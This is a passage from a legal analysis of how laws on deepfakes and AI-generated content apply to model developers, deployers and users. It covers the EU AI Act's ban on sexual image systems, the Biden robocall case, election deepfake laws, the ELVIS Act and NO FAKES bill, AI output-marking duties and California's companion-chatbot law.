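Paul Weiss advises companies to prioritise "training data filtering", which the recital calls data cleaning. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves, and this one gives data cleaning and training a model to refuse only as examples of what safeguards "could include". Providers therefore don't have to do either.

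The binding duty, in paragraph 1a, is to have reasonable and adequate safeguards if a system would otherwise foreseeably make the material. According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They should also account for known and foreseeable ways to bypass them. William Fry infers that a provider relying only on its contract terms would struggle to meet this standard. A company could presumably meet it with strong filters on requests and outputs, without changing the model itself.

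Paragraph 1a of the ban does list a system's training, alongside its design and capabilities, among the features that can make a prohibited result foreseeable. A regulator could therefore consider how a company trained its model when judging the finished product. But the offence begins only when the provider puts the system on the market or into service, and Recital 12 adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to make images. A laboratory could train a model that readily makes sexual images of real people and keep it in-house for a year without breaking the rule for providers.

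The ban gives companies a reason to change how they train models, even though it doesn't regulate training. This reason is strongest for a company like xAI, which controls both the model and the product. A studio that builds on someone else's model can't clean the training data, but it can choose a model whose developer did. If enough customers make that choice, developers that don't sell to the public will also have a commercial reason to clean their data.

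### An app built on a downloadable model

Suppose a laboratory trains an image model and publishes the weights, but offers no app or online service. A five-person studio downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model on nude photographs, and sells an app in the EU that generates a fake nude of the person in any uploaded photo.

The studio is the provider of an AI system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, so it is liable under the purpose test, even though the model was free and somebody else trained it.

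If the studio instead sells a portrait editor with no undressing button, but the editor produces a realistic nude whenever a customer types a request for one, the studio is still liable. It is liable under the safeguards test because the result is foreseeable and repeatable and nothing prevents it. If the studio adds a filter and customers find a simple phrase that gets past it, the studio has to fix the filter, but it does not have to anticipate a customer who rebuilds the software.

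A laboratory that only publishes a model's weights on a model hub is probably not liable under the ban, which applies to AI systems. The AI Act treats a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. If the laboratory also put a public demonstration of the model online, it would be the provider of that demonstration and could be liable. An open-source licence would not protect it, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover practices banned by Article 5. Separate EU rules for general-purpose models may also apply to the laboratory.

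A regulator might argue that a download package with ready-to-run software is a system. Much would then depend on whether the studio's fine-tuning was a "significant technical modification", a phrase the regulation does not define. The fine-tuning changed the model's weights, which sounds significant, but fine-tuning is cheap and routine. The Commission's draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until January 8, 2027, and the final version may settle the question.

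The ban does not cover a customer who uses the app for purely private purposes. A gossip website that uses the app to make fake nudes of politicians is a deployer and is liable, even if the app has adequate safeguards that the website got around. The model hub is not liable just for hosting the weights.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which advertise nudify tools on pages about particular people. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, linked to deepfake pornography. Only eight were shown in manipulated sexual images still online, while 22 appeared on gateway pages. The new ban seems not to cover gateway sites that only link to someone else's app, because they neither provide nor use an AI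 system.

Enforcement will probably also be hard. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, while large companies with offices in Europe are much easier to fine. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue that the ban should at least make large companies think harder about protective measures. That modest expectation is probably realistic. The ban may do more to change products like Grok than to eliminate the nudify apps it is popularly named after.

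### The British offence and its testing provision

The British government took a narrower approach to AI tools for making child sexual abuse images. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply such a tool, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence covers only tools made or adapted to produce these images, so it would not cover a general image generator with poor filters, though that generator could break the EU ban.

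The British offence applies earlier than the EU ban. If the studio in the example fine-tuned its model to make child abuse images, it would commit the offence by doing so, before it offered an app to anyone. In that narrow case the law applies to training, but not to the laboratory that trained the original model for general use.

In November 2025 the government added a provision that lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can produce child abuse images. They need authorisation because a tester may have to produce such an image, which is a crime. The provision does not require companies to test their models.

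The EU leaves this problem to national law. Its ban on systems that make child abuse material does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence. Recital 13 gives the example of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Testing whether a system makes intimate images of adults is easier, because adults can agree to the use of their photographs.

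The British offence and the testing provision may not be in force yet. The bill seems to have become law, since ministers planned to use it for a 48-hour removal rule and Shultz and colleagues describe a British rule of that kind as newly enacted. But new criminal offences in Britain often begin only when ministers make further regulations, and the testing scheme needs regulations of its own.

The offence isn't a reaction to Grok, since the government introduced it ten months before the image-editing feature appeared.

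### California's law on deepfake pornography services

California's AB 621, which took effect on January 1, 2026, also predates the worst of the Grok scandal. It lets victims and public prosecutors sue over sexually explicit deepfakes, and it covers services whose primary purpose is to create them. The undressing app would count as such a service, but Grok and the ordinary portrait editor would not, because making sexual images is not their main purpose, even if customers use them for that.

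Unlike the EU ban, AB 621 also covers businesses that keep a deepfake pornography service running, such as hosting companies. Such a business risks liability if it receives evidence of what its customer is doing and does not stop serving that customer within 30 days. After a warning, this rule might apply to a laboratory that rents its model to an undressing app over the internet, but one that only published its model's weights would have no ongoing service to withdraw.

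### The five questions

The EU ban comes closer to regulating model developers than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does, because it makes a company responsible for what its product can foreseeably generate. Its safeguards test also pushes providers to evaluate products before release, since they can hardly show that their safeguards work without testing them. Still, neither point clearly establishes that the ban regulates model developers.

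| Question | EU ban | British offence | California's AB 621 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the model developer in that role? | No, only if it also provides an AI system | Only if it makes a model for producing child abuse images | No |
| Does it apply during training? | No, but training can count as evidence and as a safeguard | Only to training for that purpose | No |
| Does it require evaluation before release? | Not expressly | No, it permits authorised testing | No |
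| Does it use a compute or capability threshold? | No, capability matters only together with poor safeguards | No, it uses a purpose test | No, it uses a purpose test |
| Does it address catastrophic harm? | No | No | No |

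## Election deepfake laws

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded phone call imitating President Biden's voice. The message told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the recording and the calls, and investigators traced nearly every step from his script to the voters' phones.

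### The Biden robocall

On January 20, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, who used software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs to make two versions of the message that day. This account comes from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies. *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024) identified the acquaintance as Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician who received $150 for the job.

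Kramer then sent the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a firm that calls lists of phone numbers and plays recorded messages. He told the firm to show, as the caller ID, the number of a local Democrat who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of a sister company, Life Corporation. Lingo Telecom was the first carrier to handle some of them.

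| Party | Layer | What it faced |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | User | $6 million FCC penalty; criminal trial and acquittal; $7,500 in damages to each of three voters |
| Paul Carpenter | User | No FCC penalty and no claim in the voters' lawsuit |
| ElevenLabs | Model developer, tool maker and deployer | No FCC penalty and no claim in the voters' lawsuit |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Distributors | Settlement of the lawsuit, with a plan to prevent similar calls |
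| Lingo Telecom | Distributor | $1 million civil penalty and stricter checks on customers |

The FCC penalized Kramer for the false caller ID, not for the cloned voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act prohibits causing a caller ID service to transmit misleading information with intent to defraud or cause harm, regardless of what the call says. The FCC set a base penalty of $1,000 per call, counted only the 3,000 calls it had verified, and doubled the total because the conduct was egregious. Kramer said he would not pay, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

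On February 8, 2024, the FCC also ruled that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover voices generated by AI. The ruling matters for AI systems that hold live conversations, but it probably changed little for calls like Kramer's, which were prerecorded anyway. Neither rule fits ElevenLabs, which placed no calls and chose no caller ID.

Lingo's offence was also about caller ID. US carriers vouch for the numbers their customers display, and Lingo had given these calls the highest level of trust without checking. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and Lingo settled for $1 million.

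New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but told jurors he meant them as a warning about AI, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). His lawyers also argued that the message never named Biden and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. The jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025.

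The League of Women Voters and three voters did better in a civil suit, partly because Kramer never responded and the court therefore took their allegations as true. A magistrate judge concluded in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that Kramer had violated the Voting Rights Act, the federal law on artificial and prerecorded calls, and two state laws on political calls. The Center Square reported that a district judge accepted the recommended damages. All three voters had recognised the fake and voted anyway.

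ElevenLabs banned the account responsible and tightened its policy on impersonating public figures in February 2024, according to GZERO Media. Its earlier policy had allowed clones of politicians' voices if they were clearly parody to listeners (Fortune (2024)). The company made these decisions itself, while every penalty in the case came from laws on telephone calls or voting that legislators had not written with AI in mind.

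### Whom the state laws bind

The *Tracker* from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, last updated on October 21, 2026, lists unexpired laws specifically on election deepfakes in 32 states, including a Hawaii law that a court has struck down. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of 29 states with laws in effect in August, plus California and Hawaii, where courts had blocked them. The totals differ partly because Public Citizen also lists California laws that those rulings did not cover, including one enacted in September.

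Five of the 32 states had passed such a law before the robocall. The other 27 did so afterwards, but 2024 was a presidential election year, so the timing alone doesn't show that their laws were reactive. The evidence is stronger for California's AB 2839, because the state's legislative findings cited the robocall. The Texas and Minnesota laws cannot be reactions to it, since they date from 2019 and 2023.

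Texas and Minnesota regulate people who create or publish deepfakes. Texas makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Because the law covers only video, it would not apply to a call like Kramer's. According to aiforlawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, Minnesota's law criminalises knowingly distributing a deepfake within 90 days before an election with intent to influence voters. Maryland passed a year-round ban in 2026.

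Most other states allow election deepfakes if they carry a label. Some, including Colorado and Utah, require details such as who made the deepfake, when, and how they edited it. These duties fall mainly on campaigns, though a briefing for the Alaska Legislature (2025) describes the typical law as also covering others who knowingly circulate a deepfake, such as influencers. The Brennan Center (2024) found that most states apply their rules only for a set period before an election, usually 90 or 120 days. Separate laws, which are not specific to elections, require AI generators to mark their output.

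California divided the duties between two laws:

- **AB 2655** required large online platforms to block "materially deceptive" content about candidates, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* describes it. This was a duty on distributors.
- **AB 2839** applied to any person, committee or other entity that knowingly distributed such content with malice. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, it covered the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after. This was mainly a duty on users.

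Neither law required anything of the company whose model made the deepfake.

### Why the California laws fell

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on September 17, 2024, and Christopher Kohls sued within minutes. Kohls, who makes satirical videos, had used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in one of them to mock her presidential campaign. The video carried a parody label, but Newsom had publicly denounced it, according to Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). Others, including X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee, later brought their own challenges.

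In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down California's AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal protection for services that host other people's content. States cannot enforce laws that conflict with Section 230, so he ruled that "the entire statute is preempted" (Daily Journal, *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law*, 2025). He said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos" (Colorado Politics, 2025).

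The judge did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. According to a court filing published by Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a legal group on the challengers' side, he did not need to because California had agreed not to enforce the law against any provider of an interactive computer service.

Mendez struck down AB 2839 later that month on First Amendment grounds. In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Mendez found that the law treated speech differently according to its topic, viewpoint and speaker. It covered fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that could help one. It also gave broadcasters and websites more lenient rules than people like Kohls, and this leniency toward distributors counted against the law.

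A law of this kind must pass strict scrutiny, which means that it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the Biden robocall as an example of the danger. But he held that the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. He suggested several:

1. cover only false speech that actually interferes with voters, or coerces or intimidates them;
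2. cover only demonstrably false facts, such as the time, place or manner of voting;
3. let only the candidates who were harmed sue, instead of almost anyone who received the content;
4. rely on fact-checking, public education and replies from other speakers.

California compared AB 2839 to the rules against fraud and defamation, which the First Amendment permits. Judge Mendez rejected the comparison because the law required only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to cause harm. He also found the law too vague.

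The robocall partly supports his view that narrower laws can work. Kramer's message misled people about the effect of voting in a primary, so a law against false claims about voting procedure might well cover it. Older laws did lead to penalties, but most of them were telephone laws, which do not apply to a video on a social network. California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract them. The challengers' expert answered that tools such as X's Community Notes and Grok could flag them at scale. The state had to prove that alternatives would fail, so the challengers didn't have to show that these tools work well enough to protect an election.

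A federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026 for similar reasons. The law covered content with a "risk of harming" a candidate, a broader category than fraud and defamation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says*.

California has appealed the AB 2655 ruling. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, but the appeals court does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

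### The Minnesota cases

Minnesota's election deepfake law remains in force, but the courts have not yet decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged the law. In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the trial court's refusal to block it while the case continues, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026). The appeals court found only that the trial court had not abused its discretion.

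X sued separately, arguing that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law, as it had argued in California. Judge Laura Provinzino rejected the claim in December 2025 because X lacked standing, the requirement that a plaintiff face a real injury. X had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with the specific intent the law requires, Bloomberg Law reported. The court had already put X's constitutional claims on hold until the end of the Kohls appeal, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). The court does not seem to have ruled on them since.

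X got different results mostly because the two states wrote their laws differently. California's AB 2655 imposed duties on platforms, so X could challenge it. Minnesota's law punishes people who spread a deepfake to influence voters, and a platform that merely hosts the video does not have that aim.

### Would a duty on model developers survive?

Only the AB 2655 ruling fits a pattern of courts shifting legal duties from platforms to others in the supply chain. AB 2839, which was also struck down, mainly regulated people who publish. Section 230 also limits states much more than Congress, which can make exceptions to its own statutes. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images.

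Section 230 would probably give a model developer little protection against a duty to test its models or secure their weights, because such a duty would not treat the developer as the publisher of anyone's post. Mendez's remark that platforms had nothing to do with the videos would not help the developer either, because its model generated them. The developer would have a better argument against a law making it liable for each deceptive picture, since the user who wrote the prompt is partly responsible for the picture.

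The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle, but how big depends on the duty the law imposes. A state might, for example, require every image model to refuse to show a candidate doing something that never happened. That rule would single out political content and block parody along with deception, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, as Judge Mendez did to AB 2839. The rule might even fare worse than AB 2839, because the model would have to refuse or comply before anyone could tell whether the customer will label the picture before posting it.

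A duty to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon does not depend on a political message, so a court could treat it as a rule about conduct and apply the more lenient *O'Brien* test. A developer might still argue that training a model is expressive.

Losing Section 230 protection could in theory strengthen that argument, because content that comes from the company might count as its own speech. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* describes this trade-off and an August 2026 decision that casts doubt on it. Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's limits on personalised social media feeds for minors, reasoning that the feeds reflect users' interests and not the platforms' own message. A court could reason similarly about a model that generates whatever image a customer requests.

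The few cases AI companies have brought against such duties are at an early stage. xAI failed to get a preliminary order against a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and it has appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That law regulates model developers much more directly than any election deepfake law does.

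xAI also sued over Minnesota's separate ban on AI nudification, which it challenged five days before the ban took effect on August 1, 2026. A judge refused to suspend the ban, finding that the company would have acted sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, MPR News (2026) reported.

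The election cases leave open whether a duty on developers would survive a full trial. Neither defeat shows that it would, and none of the laws that courts struck down imposed such a duty.

### When a chatbot gives voters the wrong answer

Election deepfake laws cover faked depictions. AB 2839, for example, defined deceptive content as audio or visual media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. A chatbot's text answer that gives a voter the wrong registration deadline is not a faked recording of anyone, and it falls outside laws that require someone to knowingly spread a deepfake.

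A chatbot's error about a deadline may keep someone from voting, just as a fake robocall may. False statements about voting procedure are among the things Mendez suggested a narrower law could cover. A law on chatbot errors would still need a different standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, because the company usually doesn't know that a particular answer is wrong. That duty would fall on the deployer, which can connect its chatbot to current official information or have it refer voters to an election office.

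### The five questions

For the election deepfake laws described here, the answer to all five questions is no. They do not bind developers for developing models, do not apply during training and do not require evaluation before release. Creating a deepfake is part of the offence in Texas's law, but "creating" there means making a particular video, not training the model that produced it.

The laws also have no compute or capability threshold. Whether they apply depends on the timing of the election, what the fake shows and what the person spreading it intended. A stolen election would be a grave harm, but it would not meet the frontier-model laws' definition of a catastrophic one.

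## Laws on voice and likeness

In April 2023 a songwriter using the name Ghostwriter977 released "Heart on My Sleeve", a duet in the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, without either singer's involvement. Ghostwriter977 had made it with AI voice-cloning tools, and Universal Music Group took legal action after it went viral, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Tennessee snatches voice from jaws of artificial intelligence*. Eleven months after the song's release, the General Assembly of Tennessee, the centre of the US country music business, passed the *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, or ELVIS Act, which took effect on July 1, 2024.

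### How far the song explains the ELVIS Act

Nothing in the text of the ELVIS Act marks it as a reactive law. It names no song and contains no findings, and its title honours Elvis Presley, who died in 1977, long before AI voice cloning. Law firms, however, often introduce the Act by mentioning the fake Drake song, and Wilson Sonsini also mentions TikTok videos of a fake Tom Cruise.

Two of the Act's provisions do fit the song's circumstances. Tennessee's older statute, from 1984, protected a person's name, photograph and likeness but did not mention voices, an obvious gap when someone imitated a singer by sound alone. The new Act defines "voice" to include a simulation. It also lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract, which would suit a company in Universal's position. But any cloned song would have exposed the same gap, and record companies had reason to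 want both changes anyway. It is hard to say more than that the song probably helped the bill advance.

### What the ELVIS Act prohibits

The Act makes three kinds of conduct grounds for a lawsuit:

- using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness in advertising or fundraising without consent;
- publishing or performing someone's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise it;
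- distributing a tool for producing a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness, again with knowledge that the person did not authorise it.

If the Act had been in force in 2023, Ghostwriter977 could have been liable for publishing the song, and a streaming service might have been liable for keeping it online after learning that the voices were fake. Alston & Bird note that violations are also misdemeanours, punishable by up to 11 months and 29 days in prison. The Act exempts news, satire, parody and some other uses to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

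Newspapers and television stations that carry an advertisement face a stricter standard. They can be liable if they reasonably should have known that the use was unauthorised, according to JD Supra's *Tennessee Expands Right-of-Publicity Statute to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes*.

### The purpose test

The Act's rule on tools reaches further up the supply chain than its other rules. It applies to an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device" if its "primary purpose or function" is the production of "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness". The word "algorithm" seems broad enough to include a trained model. But the purpose test narrows the rule, because a tool that can imitate a particular person is covered only if that is mainly what it is for or mainly what it does.

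| Product | Main purpose or function | Likely result under the ELVIS Act |
|---|---|---|
| A site selling voice clones of named singers | Producing the voices of particular people | Liable, if it knows the singers did not agree |
| A service that clones any voice from an uploaded recording | Producing whichever voice the customer supplies | Probably not liable, but a court could disagree |
| A general audio model that generates speech, music and sound effects | Producing audio of all kinds | Not liable |

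The second product is harder to classify because a customer who uploads a recording of Drake gets the voice of a particular, identifiable individual. A singer's lawyer could argue that cloning particular individuals is all the service does. The company would answer that its main purpose is not to clone any one person's voice, that many customers clone their own voices, and that it did not know about this customer. Its position would be weaker if it put a "Drake" button on its home page. Wilson Sonsini considers it unsettled how courts will interpret the phrase.

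The Act does not cover the general audio model, because imitating an identifiable person is at most a small part of what the model does and its developer seldom knows whose voice a customer will imitate. The Act also prohibits only distributing the tool or making it available, so it does not cover training. If somebody downloads the model, fine-tunes it on one singer's recordings and shares the result, the new file has the purpose that the Act describes. The person who shared it may then be liable, but the laboratory that trained the original model is not.

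Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) read the rule more broadly, as aimed at those responsible for any AI model or platform that lets users make AI-generated audio tracks. That reading does not fit the law as enacted. The firm quotes a version of the clause that refers to "an individual's photograph, voice, or likeness", but the enacted clause includes the words "particular, identifiable", which exclude a general model.

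A purpose test works almost in the opposite way to a capability threshold. As a model becomes able to do more things, imitating one person becomes a smaller share of its function, and the Act becomes less likely to apply. The Act would be less likely to impose liability for an audio model that could imitate anyone alive after hearing three seconds of speech than for a crude program that imitates only one singer.

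### The NO FAKES bill

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a pending bipartisan bill, would similarly give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A digital replica is a new, highly realistic computer-generated imitation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. The right would last for up to 70 years after death.

The bill's rule on tools is more detailed than Tennessee's. A company would be liable for offering a product or service if any of the following is true:

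1. it is "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people;
2. it has only limited commercial significance apart from that use;
3. the company, or someone working with it, markets it for that use.

Congress used much the same structure in 1998 for tools that break copy protection. The marketing test is the main addition to the Tennessee approach, because it could apply to a general voice-cloning service that advertises fake Drake vocals, even if the service has other uses.

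The bill also has an explicit safe harbour for companies whose products can make replicas. They would not be liable, directly or indirectly, for the replicas their customers publish unless the product meets one of the three tests. Under the ELVIS Act, the developer of a general audio model has to argue that the model's purpose is something other than making replicas. The bill would settle most of that argument in the developer's favour. OpenAI, Google and IBM support the bill, according to TheWrap's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*. The safe harbour is probably one reason for their support.

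A company that sells a prohibited tool would owe each injured person at least $25,000 per product, so a site that cloned 50 singers without permission could owe $1.25 million. The company would be liable only if it knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that its product was of the prohibited kind.

Platforms would have to remove a replica as soon as technically and practically feasible after a valid notice. Sites built around user uploads would also have to take down later uploads that match the removed file's digital fingerprint. Some of these rules address critics' objections to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A person whose upload is removed could send a counter-notice, and the platform could restore the material after 14 days unless the other side sues. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000.

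Notices under the bill could cover tools as well as pictures and songs. A model hub would probably have to remove a downloadable model that clones Drake's voice if the singer's representatives complain, but the general model it was built from could stay. App stores that register for the bill's protection would have a similar reason to delist a cloning app, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require them to do. Section 230 would not protect any of these companies, because the bill classifies the new right as intellectual property and Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property claims.

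The bill would override some state laws on replicas in expressive works but would preserve claims that existed on January 2, 2025, so the ELVIS Act would remain in force.

The No Fakes Act is not yet law. The Senate Judiciary Committee cleared the bill in June 2026 (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026), but it still awaits a vote by the full Senate. On November 21, Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass it. Lawmakers returned from Thanksgiving for the final three weeks of their term (National Law Review, *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026*, 2026). Unless both houses pass the bill in that time, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

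### New York and California

The digital replica laws of New York and California mostly protect performers from the companies that hire them. Since January 2025, both states have refused to enforce certain contract clauses that let a producer use a digital replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person. A clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer was not represented by a lawyer or a union in the negotiation. These laws were more a response to the 2023 actors' strike, which was partly over such replicas, than to the Drake song.

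Another California law, AB 1836, lets heirs sue anyone who makes or distributes an unauthorised replica of a dead celebrity in a film or recording. New York has had its own rule on dead performers since 2021. In the five-layer scheme, these laws bind users, such as a film studio that orders a replica, and distributors who release the result. They place no duty on the laboratory whose model the studio used.

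On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed further changes to California's civil and criminal laws on likeness and false impersonation. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes them as targeting fraudsters who use deepfakes to impersonate Californians or to make explicit content without consent. By that description, these changes also mainly regulate users.

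### Denmark's bill is not in force

Denmark's plan to give people rights over their own faces and voices has attracted attention since June 2025, when the government agreed on it with six opposition parties, but it is still a bill. AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), a translation of an early draft, gives a starting date of March 31, 2026. The government did not introduce a bill before the general election, and Denmark had no such law by the March date or by a later starting date in July.

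Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill, L 49, on October 8, 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). It went to a committee after its first reading on October 22. RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana* reports that the government wants the law to take effect on January 1, 2027. Parliament does not seem to have passed it by early December.

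A Danish bill would amend the Copyright Act to prohibit anyone from publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance, voice or movements without consent. IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* (2026) explains that this protection would cover everyone, including foreigners, and last until 50 years after death. The publisher would have to prove consent. Victims could sue for compensation and removal, but the bill would not create a new crime.

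The Danish bill would ban publishing an imitation, but making one in private would remain lawful, and the ban places no duty on whoever supplied the tool. Biometric Update's *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses* describes quick removal by large platforms as a priority. The bill therefore covers users and distributors, and is narrower in this respect than the ELVIS Act despite its more ambitious reputation. It exempts satire and political criticism, but not misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, and courts will have difficulty separating the two.

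To show why such a law is needed, IBTimes UK cites the Biden robocall and a Hong Kong fraud in which a fake video conference led an employee to transfer about HK$200 million. In the statement quoted by Biometric Update, Stampe spoke of misinformation and "digital identity theft" only in general terms, which is not enough to link the bill to either incident.

### Duties to mark AI output

A different group of laws does bind companies that build generators, including some that also train the models. These laws require the generators' output to carry a mark, which can be metadata (a record attached to the file) or a watermark (a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself). Software can detect the mark and identify where the file came from, known as its provenance.

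California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires providers of popular image, video and audio generators to mark the output. As passed in 2024, the Act also applies further down the supply chain, to systems that providers license to others. A provider must require its licensees by contract to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it.

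Two 2026 laws, SB 1000 and AB 2713, extend the Act and secure people's access to provenance information, according to Mondaq (2026). SB 1000 took effect immediately. The governor's office also lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the September 30 measures. Watermarks need this protection because they are useless if the next person in the chain can lawfully remove them.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides similar duties between providers and deployers. A provider of a system that generates audio, pictures, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, as far as technically feasible. A deployer who uses a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work. These duties began on August 2, 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until December 2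 to add the marks.

Both laws regulate a generator's output but not its abilities. If a company improves its voice model until nobody can tell a clone from the real speaker, it must still mark the recording, as before. The company does not have to make the model worse at imitating people, find out what else the model can do, or delay its release.

Marks also have practical limits. They would have done little for the New Hampshire voters who answered a call in Biden's voice, since phone calls do not carry metadata and few people run detection software on their calls. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers can often skip the marking step. Marks are more useful to investigators and to platforms that check uploads automatically, if the file's maker used a mainstream product and left the mark in place.

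### Avoiding the purpose test

A purpose test is easy to avoid. The owner of the site that sells singers' voices could relabel it as a general voice studio, add a few anonymous narrators and let customers upload the singers' voice files themselves. The imitations would sound the same, but the owner could claim that imitating singers was no longer the site's main purpose.

The two texts partly prevent this. The ELVIS Act refers to a tool's "function" as well as its purpose, so a court could disregard the label and look at how customers use the site. The NO FAKES bill would let a court consider the marketing and whether the site's other uses are commercially significant. But a careful seller could still avoid both laws with a product that has real lawful customers and no famous names in its advertisements.

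A broader test that covered every tool able to reproduce an identifiable voice would also cover software that preserves the voices of patients who are losing the ability to speak, and tools that studios use to dub actors into other languages with their consent. In a comparable case in 1984, the Supreme Court declined to hold Sony liable for copyright infringement by owners of its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. A ban based on capability alone would also invite the kind of First Amendment challenge that defeated California's election deepfake law.

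The reply is a sound objection to a ban on capable tools, but legislators have other options. The EU ban on sexual image systems also covers general image generators that lack adequate safeguards. A similar voice law could require cloning services to check consent, for instance by asking the speaker to read a random sentence aloud. Lawful services could keep operating, and owners could no longer avoid the law by relabelling their sites. The rule would still be hard to enforce against people who run downloaded models at home.

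### The five questions

The ELVIS Act applies to model developers only if they distribute a model made mainly to imitate a particular person, and the NO FAKES bill would do much the same. The Danish bill and the replica laws of New York and California place no duties on developers merely for developing a model. The marking laws apply to a developer that also provides a generator, but not to one that only trains a model and licenses the weights.

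None of these laws or bills applies during training, uses a compute or capability threshold, or requires anyone to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities before release, although a company may have to test whether its marks work. They address lost income, fraud, humiliation and deception, none of which is catastrophic in the sense used in the frontier-model laws.

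## Companion-chatbot laws that bind the operator

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother's lawsuit, he grew deeply attached to one of them, withdrew from his family and quit his school basketball team. His parents sent him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024.

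His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind the app), its two founders and Google that October. She later told Congress that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. The death also led to a California law, SB 243, which reaches less far up the supply chain than Garcia's lawsuit because it binds only the companies that offer chatbots to the public.

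### How SB 243 came about

The evidence that SB 243 is reactive is unusually good. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), a staff analysis for an April 2025 hearing, names Sewell and describes his death. It quotes Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced the bill, as writing that the death showed "just how dangerous this technology can be for children". The governor signed the bill on October 13, 2025.

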